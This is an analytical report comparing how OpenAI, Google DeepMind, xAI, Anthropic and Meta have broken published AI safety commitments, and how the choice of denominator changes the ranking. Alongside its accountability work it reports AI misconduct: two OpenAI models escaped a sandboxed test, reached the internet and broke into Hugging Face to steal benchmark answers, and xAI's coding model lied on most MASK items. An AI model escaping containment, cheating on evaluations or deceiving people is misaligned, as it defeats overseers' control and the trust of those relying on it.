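# Comparing AI developers' broken safety commitments: how the choice of denominator changes the ranking

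## How clearer promises can produce more recorded breaches

OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta (Llama and later Muse) and xAI (Grok) build some of the most capable artificial intelligence models. All five have made public promises, most of them voluntary, about how they will keep those models safe. Journalists and nonprofit watchdogs compare the promises with what the companies do and publish the cases where the two differ.

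Ranking companies by their number of recorded breaches can place a fairly reliable company below a careless one, because a company that makes many exact promises gives outsiders more to check than one that makes a few vague ones.

### What the companies have promised

A commitment is a company's public statement that it will do, or refrain from doing, something for safety. Some commitments are on shared lists, which several companies sign in the same words, usually with a government. In 2023, the White House secured one such list of eight commitments from leading AI companies. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish protocols for evaluating their models for severe risks and limiting those risks, and four more have joined since, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous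 capabilities. On September 29, 2026, executives of all five companies and of the chipmaker Nvidia signed the newest list, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, outside auditors and a board committee to oversee all of this, according to Mint's *Sundar Pichai joins Trump, Zuckerberg, Musk*.

Other commitments come from a company's own safety framework, its published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model has them. Anthropic has its Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework, Meta its Frontier AI Framework and xAI its Risk Management Framework. Much of their content consists of what the Carnegie Endowment (2024) calls "if-then commitments," in which the company promises to put safeguard Y in place if a model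 turns out to be able to do X. Their appeal is that people who disagree about how soon the danger will come can still agree on what to do if it does.

Other commitments are one-off pledges, such as xAI's self-imposed deadline of May 10, 2025 for a finalized framework, which it missed (Çelebi, 2025, *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*). The loosest assurances have no fixed text. The forum post *What could be more topical on the EAF* alleges that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. Even if this is true, an impression left in private conversation is not a public statement, so it falls outside the definition.

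A breach is a case in which a company's conduct did not match a commitment in force at the time. The timing matters because companies revise their commitments. OpenAI, for example, was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A withdrawn commitment is one that a company removed or weakened before, or instead of, breaking it, as Anthropic did in February 2026 with its promise to pause development. Because companies contest many accusations, the strict count includes only breaches whose facts and wording nobody seriously disputes, and the broad count adds those that the company disputes.

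### Why exact wording gives outsiders more to catch

Specificity is how exactly a commitment states the action, the trigger, the date and the evidence that would show the company kept it. xAI's deadline was specific. The company had to publish a document by a particular calendar day, and the document itself would be the evidence, which anyone could look for once that day had passed.

Promises that depend on a trigger are harder to check. Google promised fresh evaluations whenever a model update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", which leaves room to argue about what is material. xAI used a number for one of its triggers. In August 2025 it promised not to deploy any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a benchmark of honesty. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article by Gallagher for the watchdog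 The Midas Project, reports that a week later xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%. Another watchdog, AI Lab Watch, noticed the mismatch, and Drew, in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, could cite the company's own published documents as evidence. xAI argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding, a dispute that arose because the promise gave an exact number but left its scope unclear.

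In February 2026, OpenAI and its critics disagreed about whether its framework required safeguards against misalignment (a model pursuing aims that its developers did not intend) for all models with high cybersecurity capability, or only for those that could also work autonomously for long periods. OpenAI held to the second reading and called its own wording "ambiguous". Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, thought the wording was clear, and Gallagher points out that no independent body exists to settle such a dispute before a model ships. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have cleared up any doubt before the release, Fortune (2026) reported. That seems fair, since OpenAI wrote the framework. The ambiguity still helps OpenAI in a record of breaches, though, because a strict count leaves out contested cases.

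A framework's specificity is separate from the number of commitments it contains. METR checked the frameworks of twelve companies, as they stood in December 2025, for nine common elements. The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta contained all nine. xAI's contained six, and lacked conditions for halting development, a procedure for drawing out a model's full capabilities in testing, and a schedule for evaluations. Yet of these five frameworks, xAI's relied most on quantitative benchmarks, which made some of its commitments more exact.

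Specific wording also doesn't guarantee that outsiders will learn of a breach. The chance that they do, given that a breach happened, is the detection probability. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the responsible approach is to "conduct frontier model training with no live internet access". That standard is clear, but the training happens inside OpenAI's own computing clusters, so an outsider would normally learn of a lapse only if OpenAI disclosed it or a model did something visible on the open internet. Exact wording raises the detection probability most when the evidence is already public.

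Legal rules now add to the pressure toward loose wording. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, with a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. Tyler Johnston, who founded The Midas Project, described the law as requiring developers to do little more than "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it". Developers therefore have a reason to put their precise promises in documents the law does not cover. Gallagher argues that Anthropic did this when it published a thin compliance document for SB 53 and kept its detailed Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. In May 2026, OpenAI published a document addressing legal requirements, the Frontier Governance Framework, and says its Preparedness Framework, which includes practices that go beyond the law, remains the foundation (OpenAI, 2026). The two companies'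 arrangements look similar from outside, but that alone does not show that their motives were the same.

Exact promises can also put pressure on the judgments they depend on. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's policy, said that its old version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", since finding that they had those capabilities could force a damaging slowdown. He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable calls. But if a company did give in to such pressure, the record would show no breach, because on paper the condition that triggers the promise was never met.

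### The arithmetic

Three factors determine how many breaches end up on a list:

recorded breaches = commitments × share broken × detection probability

Only the share of promises broken shows how well a company keeps its word. In a hypothetical example, Firm A makes 40 precise promises and breaks 10% of them, and outsiders catch 90% of the breaches. Firm B makes 5 vague promises and breaks 40% of them, and outsiders catch 10% of the breaches.

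| | Firm A | Firm B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commitments | 40 | 5 |
| Share broken | 10% | 40% |
| Breaches that happened | 4 | 2 |
| Detection probability | 90% | 10% |
| Recorded breaches | 3.6 | 0.2 |
| Recorded breaches per commitment | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| The same, corrected for detection | 0.10 | 0.40 |

The fractions are averages over many firms of each type. If breaches occur and are discovered independently across promises, a single Firm B has about an 82% chance of having no recorded breaches.

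Firm A has 18 times as many recorded breaches as Firm B. It makes eight times as many promises, its breaches are nine times as likely to come to light, and it breaks a quarter as large a share of its promises (8 × 9 × ¼ = 18). Only the last ratio measures conduct, and it favors Firm A, but the other two outweigh it.

Suppose Firm B rewrites its five promises in exact terms, so that outsiders catch 90% of its breaches too, but otherwise behaves as before. Its recorded breaches rise from 0.2 to 1.8. Its record looks nine times worse only because the public can see far more of what it does.

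The obvious fix is to divide each firm's recorded breaches by its number of commitments, though models released is another possible denominator. Dividing by commitments removes the factor of 8, but Firm A still looks worse, at 0.09 against 0.04, because the factor of 9 remains. For the two rates to be equal, outsiders would have to catch 22.5% of Firm B's breaches, more than twice the share they catch now. Below that level, Firm B has the lower rate of recorded breaches per commitment even though it is less reliable.

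Dividing again, this time by detection probability, gives the true shares and reverses the order: 0.09 / 0.9 = 0.10 for Firm A and 0.04 / 0.1 = 0.40 for Firm B.

Adjusting for detection requires knowing the detection probabilities. They are known here because the example is invented, but for the real companies they would have to be guessed. In this example, a rough guess is enough. If an observer has the right figure for Firm A, any estimate for Firm B below 40%, four times the true value, still ranks the firms correctly. A single Firm B with no recorded breaches is harder to adjust for, because zero divided by any detection probability is still zero.

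Another way to avoid the unknown is to ask companies for proof that they complied instead of looking for breaches. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* does this for the 2023 list, scoring sixteen companies on what they have publicly disclosed about each commitment. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 52%. On securing model weights, the files of learned numbers that make up a trained model, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. A company that guards its weights well but publishes nothing about it would presumably score zero too. Withholding information therefore lowers a company's score under this rubric, although it protects companies in a breach count.

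### How easy promises improve a rate

When a ranking divides breaches by commitments, a company can improve its position without breaking fewer promises. Firm B broke 2 of its 5 promises. If it adds 15 promises to do things it already does, it has broken 2 of 20, and its true share falls to 10%, the same as Firm A's. If it adds 45 instead, the share falls to 4%, and Firm B looks better than Firm A even to an observer who sees every breach.

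A shared list can have this effect even if no one intends it. If both firms sign four promises that they would have kept anyway, Firm A's true share of broken promises falls from 10% to about 9%, while Firm B's falls from 40% to 22%. Firm B's share falls much further because it made fewer promises of its own.

Whether the 2026 White House accord works like this depends on how much it requires. The commentary *Incumbent Advantage* claims that every signatory already runs all four layers of control, and notes that the accord has no deadlines or named auditors. Kumari, in *US AI accord*, treats the outside evaluator as an additional layer of scrutiny, but also notes that the text names no common auditor or single testing method. On either reading, it would be hard to show that a company had broken the accord.

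Conditional promises also inflate the total, at least for a while. Meta's framework provides for a stop to development if a model reaches the critical risk threshold and Meta cannot mitigate the risk. Until a model reaches that threshold, Meta cannot break the promise, so counting it as kept credits Meta for a commitment it has not yet had to act on.

### Rival ways to compare

The existing trackers, and the alternatives to them, differ mainly in what they divide by:

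- A plain list has no denominator; ControlAI's *Artificial Guarantees*, a collection of broken promises and inconsistent statements by AI companies and their leaders, is one.
- A rate per commitment divides breaches by the number of promises a company has made.
- A specificity-adjusted rate gives each promise a weight according to how exact it is.
- A rate per model release divides breaches by the number of models that a company put out in the same period.
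- A dated-promise comparison looks only at commitments with a deadline, as The Midas Project's Seoul Commitment Tracker does with the promise to publish a safety framework.
- A conduct grade counts no breaches and marks a company's safety practices as a whole, as the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) does on a scale from A+ to F, with the company's safety framework among the things that count toward the grade.

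Any method of counting breaches needs a rule for whether to count withdrawn commitments as broken, list them separately, or leave them out.

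## Raw breach counts for the five companies

A plain count of each company's breaches distorts the comparison, but there is a serious argument for it based on what a company gains when it makes a promise.

### The case for a plain count

Companies get credit for a promise long before anyone can check whether they keep it. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* recounts that President Biden called the 2023 White House commitments "real" and "concrete", and that a year later an Amazon vice president said they had served as a foundation for work with policymakers and with governments around the world. Even a critic, Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project, calls the Seoul commitments "an extraordinary step forward for responsible AI development" in a press release carried by the Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies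 Fell Short*. Legislators then built on the promises. As Gallagher points out, California and New York wrote their AI safety laws around the frameworks that companies already had.

If a company gets credit for a promise when it signs, keeping the promise later only delivers what the public has already credited it for. Keeping one promise can't make up for breaking another, just as a builder who finishes 36 houses does nothing for the 4 families whose houses he abandoned.

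Each broken promise also misleads particular people. Someone who used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in its first three weeks had no safety report to read, and Google's reports on older models were no help. The essay *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* asks whether Anthropic benefited from people who acted on promises it later dropped. The same question applies to any company that breaks a promise, and the answer doesn't depend on how many other promises it has made.

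A raw count is also hard to game. In the earlier example, Firm B's 45 easy promises would have left its count at 2. And using a raw count doesn't require agreement on how many promises a company has made, which is hard to determine.

The main objection to a raw breach count is that it makes companies with clear promises look worse, because breaches of clear promises are easier to identify. Defenders of the count can answer that precise promises earn more trust than vague ones, so a company that makes forty of them should be held responsible for more. This answer works only if companies get more credit for making more promises and more precise ones, and often they don't. Biden, for example, praised all the signatories of the White House commitments equally, regardless of what else each had promised.

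A plain count also gives a late document the same weight as a missing safeguard. The count is best read as the number of times a company has let down people who relied on its commitments, not the chance that it will do so again.

### The rule for entry

A ledger of breaches needs a rule that someone else could apply and get the same result. Here the window opens in February 2025, when the frameworks promised at Seoul fell due, and closes at the end of August 2026. A case enters if it meets three conditions:

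- The company had published the promise, and the promise was in force on the day in question.
- A public source documents what the company did, or failed to do, and when.
- A named critic or journalist has publicly set the conduct against the promise and argued that the company fell short.

The first condition requires care with dates, because a critic who quotes the wrong version of a policy can accuse a company of breaking a rule that it had not yet adopted or had already dropped. Google DeepMind published version 2.0 of its framework in February 2025, version 3.0 that September and version 3.1 on April 17, 2026, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. Anthropic's policy has gone from version 2.0 to version 3.4 since October 2024.

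For the strict count, a company seriously disputes a case when it gives a different account of what happened or interprets the promise in a way that would make its conduct acceptable. Arguing that the breach did no harm is not enough, because the company promised to do something, not just to avoid harm. If the promise's wording is open to reasonable disagreement and the company stays silent, the case counts as disputed and goes only into the broad count.

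Each event counts as one entry, however many promises it may have broken. Gemini 2.5 Pro's late report arguably fell short of a White House pledge, a G7 code and two parts of the Seoul commitments. If each promise counted separately, Google would get four entries for a single delay, while a company that had made only one of those promises would get one for the same conduct.

The ledger excludes promises that a company rewrote or broke by missing a stated date, because each kind raises its own problems. Gallagher's article for The Midas Project sorts its cases into categories that roughly match the ones here. It puts OpenAI and Google under evading the rules (disputed cases here), xAI under ignoring them (strict cases) and Anthropic under changing them (withdrawn commitments).

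### xAI's honesty limit

xAI has the clearest case. MASK, the benchmark in its promise, measures whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. Ren, Agarwal, Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, present the tendency of AI systems to lie to humans as something that developers need to monitor. A tester asks the model a neutral question to find out what it believes, then asks again in a setting that gives it a reason to lie. In one test item, the model plays a marketing assistant at the San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. If the answer contradicts what the model said when asked neutrally, it counts as a lie.

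xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 made it a condition of deployment that a model have "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK". AI Lab Watch quotes the sentence in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* and notes that it contains no exception for particular uses. The 71.9% score of the coding model that followed, Grok Code Fast 1, comes from the company itself, in xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025).

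That is the share of questions on which the model held a consistent belief and explicitly contradicted it. The remaining 28.1% includes refusals and evasions as well as honest answers. AI Lab Watch cites results for an older xAI model, Grok 2, which lied on 63% of questions, was honest on 14% and did something else on 23%.

In the model card, xAI suggests that its safety training may have raised the rate by teaching the model to answer every query that shows no clear harmful intent. It adds that it expects people to use the model for coding rather than as a general assistant, so the results "do not currently pose serious concerns". Gallagher takes this as a claim that the threshold did not apply, and replies that the risk of losing control is arguably greater when a model acts on its own, as coding agents do.

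The model card for Grok Code Fast 1 defends the release as low risk and never claims an exemption from the limit. It also states that people can use the model for general-purpose chat, and gives this as the reason for running most of the same tests as on Grok 4. There may be doubt about the scope of the promise, but xAI did not rely on it here, so the case is included in the strict count.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, told The Information that xAI was breaking its policy "and trying to do so quietly". xAI had not replied about a week after he first posted his criticism, according to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, as republished on the AI Lab Watch site.

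AI Lab Watch, which caught this breach, argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, since it measures a model's willingness to lie on request. It adds that a 50% limit would be far too high even for a relevant test. The best-documented breach in this count is therefore of a limit that, by AI Lab Watch's account, would have offered almost no protection. xAI's later Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49%, just under the limit, so it does not count as a breach.

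Some other xAI cases come close to counting as broken promises. In the framework, xAI also promised that models with dangerous capabilities would answer fewer than 1 in 20 "restricted queries". Grok Code Fast 1 answered none of the harmful requests in xAI's own refusal set but completed 17% of the tasks in AgentHarm, a public benchmark of malicious tasks for AI agents. Whether that breaks the promise depends on which queries count as restricted, and AI Lab Watch observed only that xAI had not said whether it met the threshold. AI Lab Watch also disbelieved xAI's claim that its security could stop a motivated thief outside government, and pointed to Elon Musk's statement that an engineer had taken the company's code. That claim described xAI's existing security, so even if it was false, it was not a broken promise.

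The handling of Grok 4 was closer to a breach. xAI released it in July 2025 and published its first model card only in August. Google drew a formal complaint for a similar delay, but AI Lab Watch, which criticizes the Grok 4 release at length, doesn't tie the late card to a commitment. The delay therefore fails the third condition and isn't counted, so xAI benefits from its critics' focus on other problems.

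### Google's late and missing reports

On March 25, 2025, Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available free to anyone, under the label "Experimental", but published no safety results that day. According to *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025), the company was promoting the model as its most capable yet and claimed that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins".

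In 2023, Google promised the White House a report on every major public release more powerful than the current state of the art. Each report was to cover safety evaluations, significant limitations, effects on society and the results of adversarial testing, in which people try to make the model misbehave. Google advertised this model as ahead of the field, so the promise seems to cover it, which supports the critics. The G7 code that Google agreed to later in 2023 and the Seoul commitments of 2024 contain similar promises. At Seoul, companies also promised to explain "how, if at all," outside actors such as governments take part in assessing their models.

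*Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, by the activist group PauseAI, describes the sequence of events. On April 3, Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that there was no model card because the release was experimental. On April 9, Fortune reported that Google had not answered its direct questions about testing by the UK's AI Security Institute, though the company said it had tested the model internally before release. The card came out on April 16, 22 days after the model, and did not mention outside testing. On April 28, Google added a reference to "third party external testers" without naming them. Technical reports up to June didn't name them either.

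PauseAI accuses Google of violating only the "spirit" of its promise to assess risks before deployment, since Google did test the model but published the results late. It calls the violation of the promise to explain the role of outsiders explicit, because Google did not answer reporters who asked about it. Sixty UK lawmakers signed an open letter about the second promise (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). The letter, PauseAI UK's *Dear Sir Demis* (2025), calls the release "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public".

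Google denied the charge. A spokesperson told TIME that the company was fulfilling its commitments, including those made at Seoul, and that its models undergo checks "including by UK AISI and other third-party testers". The spokesperson said this was also true of Gemini 2.5. Google thereby provided some of the information that reporters had requested months earlier.

The case against Google is strong, but it belongs only in the broad count, not the strict one, because Google's defense relies on leeway in the wording of the commitments. The White House pledge, as Nolan and Kahn describe it, requires a report but doesn't say that it must appear on launch day. The Seoul text allows companies to withhold information when publishing it would raise risks or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. It is also unclear whether the phrase "if at all" obliges a company to say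 publicly which government tested which model.

The second case concerns Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini uses more computation on hard questions. Google updated it on February 12, 2026, and its score on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, reached 84.6%. Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. In its framework, Google promised new evaluations for any update that materially increased performance, and this increase seems material. Google published no new safety results when it released the update.

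When The Midas Project asked, a Google spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations covered it. On follow-up, Google added that it had "conducted additional safety evaluations" and found the model safe to launch. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think* now describes the current version of the mode as "built on top of Gemini 3.1 Pro", and the article *Gemini Takes the Lead* attributes Gemini 3 Deep Think's gains to the same model. If that attribution is right, users had a new frontier model for seven days while Google pointed to an evaluation of its predecessor.

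Zvi's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* reports Google's corrected position that the update didn't trigger the framework's requirements, but that Google had run extra tests anyway and would soon share them. Zvi found both the argument and the delay unacceptable. He also quotes Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, who thought critics were missing the point. Brown argued that anyone willing to pay for enough computation could already get more out of existing models than Deep Think offered, so safety tests should measure what a model can do on a large budget. Brown wrote this when people believed Deep Think was the old model with better supporting software, and Zvi thinks the new model it runs on better explains the jump in performance.

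Google's promise covers increases in performance whatever their source, so Brown's point does not exempt Google. But the promise, as Gallagher quotes it, is to evaluate, and Google says it did. The lapse was in publication. An outsider can't tell whether the tests came before the release, so this case also belongs in the broad count. Zvi adds that, according to Google's later safety reports, the mode looked no more dangerous than Gemini 3.1 Pro after allowing for its higher cost. That affects how much the lapse mattered, but it still counts as a lapse.

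### OpenAI's reports and safeguards

Nolan and Kahn mention in passing a similar failure at OpenAI. The company released Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, in February 2025 but published the agent's system card (OpenAI's name for a safety report) only weeks later. Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told them that such failures were "particularly disappointing" because the companies had promised safety reports to the White House and the G7.

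OpenAI's Deep Research has received far less attention than Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but a fair count has to treat the two alike. Both companies had made the same pledge, and both published a report weeks after releasing the product. Nolan and Kahn give no reply from OpenAI, but it could make the same argument about timing that Google did, so the case belongs in the broad count.

In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card and told TechCrunch that none was due because it was not a frontier model. The White House wording supports that defense, since it covers models more powerful than the current state of the art, and Google had already released Gemini 2.5 Pro. The G7 code supports it less. Under that code, companies should report publicly on the capabilities and limitations of "advanced AI systems", which need not outperform every rival. Whether GPT-4.1 counts as advanced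 is a matter of judgment. The broad count includes this case, but it is the weakest one there.

GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released in February 2026, is a harder case. Chief executive Sam Altman called it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity", according to Fortune. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may not release a High model until it has put safeguards in place. OpenAI listed several, including safety training, automated monitoring and a system that limits the advanced capabilities to trusted users. These mostly guard against people misusing the model. The framework also called for safeguards against the model itself, in case it deceived its developers, sabotaged safety research or hid what it could do.

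The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing the model without that second set of safeguards. Gallagher found that on page 29 of its safety report, OpenAI acknowledges that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. OpenAI defended itself with its narrower reading of the framework, under which a model needs these safeguards only if it also has long-range autonomy.

OpenAI put that clarification in the safety report it published with the model (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). Before the release, the framework's sentence was in force without the clarification, so the ledger entry has to be based on that sentence alone. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, similarly argued that OpenAI should have followed its plan or changed it before the release. He said the plan did not look ambiguous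 to him.

Even on OpenAI's reading, the facts are uncertain. The company said that GPT-5.3-Codex showed no long-range autonomy on "proxy evaluations" and that its internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, agreed. But it admitted that it had no definitive way to measure that ability. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Because both the wording and the facts are disputed, this case belongs in the broad count. A finding by California's attorney general under SB 53 could change that, but the office would not tell Fortune whether it was investigating.

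### When a harmful incident is a breach

In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a locked-down test environment, as the company itself disclosed that month. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, and the other was a stronger model that it had not released. The models used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the open internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. This account comes from Nolan (2026), *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*.

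The break-in was serious regardless of what OpenAI had promised, but it counts as a breach only if a promise covered it. OpenAI's framework sets out duties that the company must meet once a model has certain capabilities, but it does not guarantee that its models will never attack anyone. Two of those duties are relevant here.

The first duty applies at the Critical level, the framework's highest. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-defended real systems without help, or carry out a wholly new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal. OpenAI promised to then "halt further development" until it had "specified" safeguards and security standards fit for that level. Calvin thought the unreleased model looked "awfully like" it met the definition. On a plain reading, Johnston agreed, but he conceded there was room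 to argue. The definition refers to flaws "of all severity levels", and it is unclear whether those used against Hugging Face were severe enough.

Calvin described the duty as implementing safeguards before development continues, but the passage Nolan quotes requires OpenAI only to have "specified" the standards, which a company could do by writing a document.

The second duty applies at the High level, which OpenAI had already assigned to GPT-5.6, and requires safeguards against misalignment for large-scale use inside the company. The GPT-5.3-Codex case concerned the same kind of protection. OpenAI's earlier defense is much weaker here, because the models reportedly ran independently for days. Johnston's question, "where are the safeguards now", is fair, although the July attack does not prove that GPT-5.3-Codex, a different model, had the same autonomy in February.

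OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about whether the models were Critical. A spokesperson called the incident "unprecedented" and promised a technical report after a review. According to Fortune, OpenAI said in August that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached a critical threshold, and that the company had paused some internal work involving Astra until it had stronger security controls. This shows that OpenAI acted on its framework within weeks of the disclosure, but not whether it should have acted earlier. The broad count includes the incident once, under the duties to halt and to guard against misalignment.

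A similar incident at another company might have counted differently in the ledger. In a survey from late 2025, the Future of Life Institute looked for promises to notify governments about dangerous models and found none from OpenAI, Meta or xAI. Anthropic had promised to tell a US government body if a model needed more protection than ASL-2, one of the safety levels in its policy. Google said it would "aim to share relevant information" if a model posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. If each company had hidden a dangerous model from governments, Anthropic would have broken a promise, Google might have, and the other three would not have broken a promise of this type.

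The Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index describes a strike in the US campaign against Iran that reportedly killed around 120 children. Asked about Anthropic's possible role, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know how the military had used the company's system. He maintained that the use "doesn't even violate our red lines" because a human had made the final decision. Those red lines concern domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and on his account neither applied. The count therefore includes no breach for the strike, but outsiders can't check Amodei's conclusion if he didn't know how the military had used the system.

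This section leaves two other agent incidents from 2026 unclassified, one involving a Medicare portal and the other tests run by the security company Irregular. Neither counts for or against any company, because an entry requires conduct that contradicted a sentence in a published policy.

### Anthropic and Meta

Neither company has an entry, which warrants more suspicion than an entry would. Anthropic made some of the most detailed promises of the five, so one would expect at least a few lapses.

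Much of the criticism of Anthropic concerns changes to its rules, above all the February 2026 rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which belongs with the withdrawn commitments. The thin compliance document it published for SB 53 may have been disappointing, but Gallagher cites no promise to submit the stronger one. One item in ControlAI's collection contrasts Amodei's warning that AI could cause large-scale destruction within one to three years with the charge that the company lobbied against enforcing safety standards in California. A prediction is not a commitment, so even if the charge is accurate, it shows inconsistency rather than a breach.

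Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in June 2026, and within days the US Commerce Department ordered its suspension on national security grounds, according to the Future of Life Institute. The order shows that officials were worried about the model, but not that Anthropic had skipped a safeguard it had promised.

The wording of Anthropic's central promise made a breach hard to prove. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that "keep risks below acceptable levels". An outsider would have to show that a model was that dangerous and that the remaining risk was too high, and Anthropic makes both judgments itself. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has sections on when risk reports are due, what they must contain and how much access external reviewers get. An outsider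 could check these, so future entries against Anthropic may well come from those sections.

Meta's closest case to a breach is Llama 4, released in April 2025. Nolan and Kahn note that critics faulted its safety report for being short and lacking detail. The White House pledge lists what a report should contain, so omitting any of those items would be a breach, but Nolan and Kahn don't mention a missing item. A short report with little detail may still comply, so the case is not counted as a breach here.

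The Future of Life Institute also reports that Meta has enforced a non-disparagement agreement, and thinks this undermines an otherwise reasonable whistleblowing policy. Enforcing the agreement might be a breach if the policy promised not to, but the institute doesn't quote any such promise.

The window's opening date also helps Meta. In July 2024, Stein-Perlman told Transformer that Meta did not appear to test whether its models could copy themselves, a task that the White House commitments name explicitly. A Meta spokesperson conceded that the company did not test for this specifically, but said that it assessed models for autonomous cyber capabilities, which could be a precursor. Meta's concession and the explicit wording of the commitments would have made this a candidate for the strict count, but it came seven months before the window opens. The same article describes a case against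 OpenAI from that time, a bug bounty program that excluded problems with the models themselves, so an earlier opening date would add to both companies' records.

The article also shows how loose wording keeps a company off such lists. Google, Microsoft and Meta had reward programs that excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. Stein-Perlman said the promise was so vague that even a program with many exclusions "arguably complies with the commitment".

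### The ledger and the totals

| Company | Date | Promise | What happened | Company's reply | Count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Feb 2025 | Report on major new models | Deep Research system card came weeks late | None reported | Broad only |
| Google | Mar 2025 | Report on major new models; explain the role of outsiders in testing | Gemini 2.5 Pro model card came 22 days late; no early answer on government testing | "Experimental" release; commitments fulfilled | Broad only |
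| OpenAI | Apr 2025 | Report publicly on advanced systems | No system card for GPT-4.1 | Not a frontier model | Broad only |
| xAI | Aug 2025 | Deploy only below 50% dishonesty on MASK | Grok Code Fast 1 released at 71.9% | Coding model, so no serious concern | Strict and broad |
| OpenAI | Feb 2026 | Misalignment safeguards at High cyber capability | GPT-5.3-Codex released, allegedly without them | Wording "ambiguous"; needed only with long-range autonomy | Broad only |
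| Google | Feb 2026 | New evaluations after a material gain in performance | Deep Think update released without published results | Not required, but extra tests done | Broad only |
| OpenAI | Jul 2026 | Halt development at Critical; misalignment safeguards at High | Models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face | No answer on whether they were Critical | Broad only |

"Late" in the table means after the model's release, since none of these promises named a day. The totals, which are this reference's own count, come out as follows:

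| Company | Strict count | Broad count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 0 | 4 |
| Google DeepMind | 0 | 2 |
| xAI | 1 | 1 |
| Anthropic | No entry | No entry |
| Meta | No entry | No entry |

On the strict count, xAI has the worst record and the other four companies are tied. On the broad count, OpenAI is worst, Google second and xAI third. The difference in xAI's rank comes entirely from how breaches are counted.

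Anthropic and Meta have no rank on either count. Their blanks are weak evidence of good conduct, because a company that watchdogs examine less will collect fewer entries, and Meta doesn't appear in Gallagher's list of cases at all. Treating the blanks as zeros would place both companies joint best on the broad count.

A few judgment calls could change these rankings. If Google's months without an answer about government testing counted as an undisputed breach, Google would tie with xAI on the strict count. OpenAI's lead on the broad count depends on two reporting cases from early 2025, GPT-4.1 and Deep Research. Without GPT-4.1, OpenAI would still lead Google 3 to 2, but without either they would tie at 2. If Llama 4's thin report counted as a breach, Meta would have 1 on the broad count, the same as xAI.

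## Breaches per commitment made

Someone deciding whether to believe a company's next promise needs to know what share of its promises it breaks, rather than how many. That share is the number of breaches divided by the number of promises.

Dividing breaches by commitments adjusts for how many chances each company has had to break a promise. Suppose one company has made five promises and another forty, and each breaks 5% of its promises at random. The first has about a 23% chance of breaking at least one, and the second about an 87% chance. A plain list of offenders will usually include the second and omit the first, although they are equally trustworthy. A raw count also discourages commitments, because a new promise can only hurt a company's record and the safest course is to make none. With a rate, a company can improve its record by making new promises and keeping them.

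Companies don't number their promises, so the denominator depends on where the person counting decides one promise ends and the next begins. A shared list avoids part of this problem, because every company that signed it has the same denominator, however someone splits the text.

### The White House list of 2023

The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* has eight commitments under the headings of safety, security and trust. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed in July 2023. xAI did not sign, so it has no score on this list.

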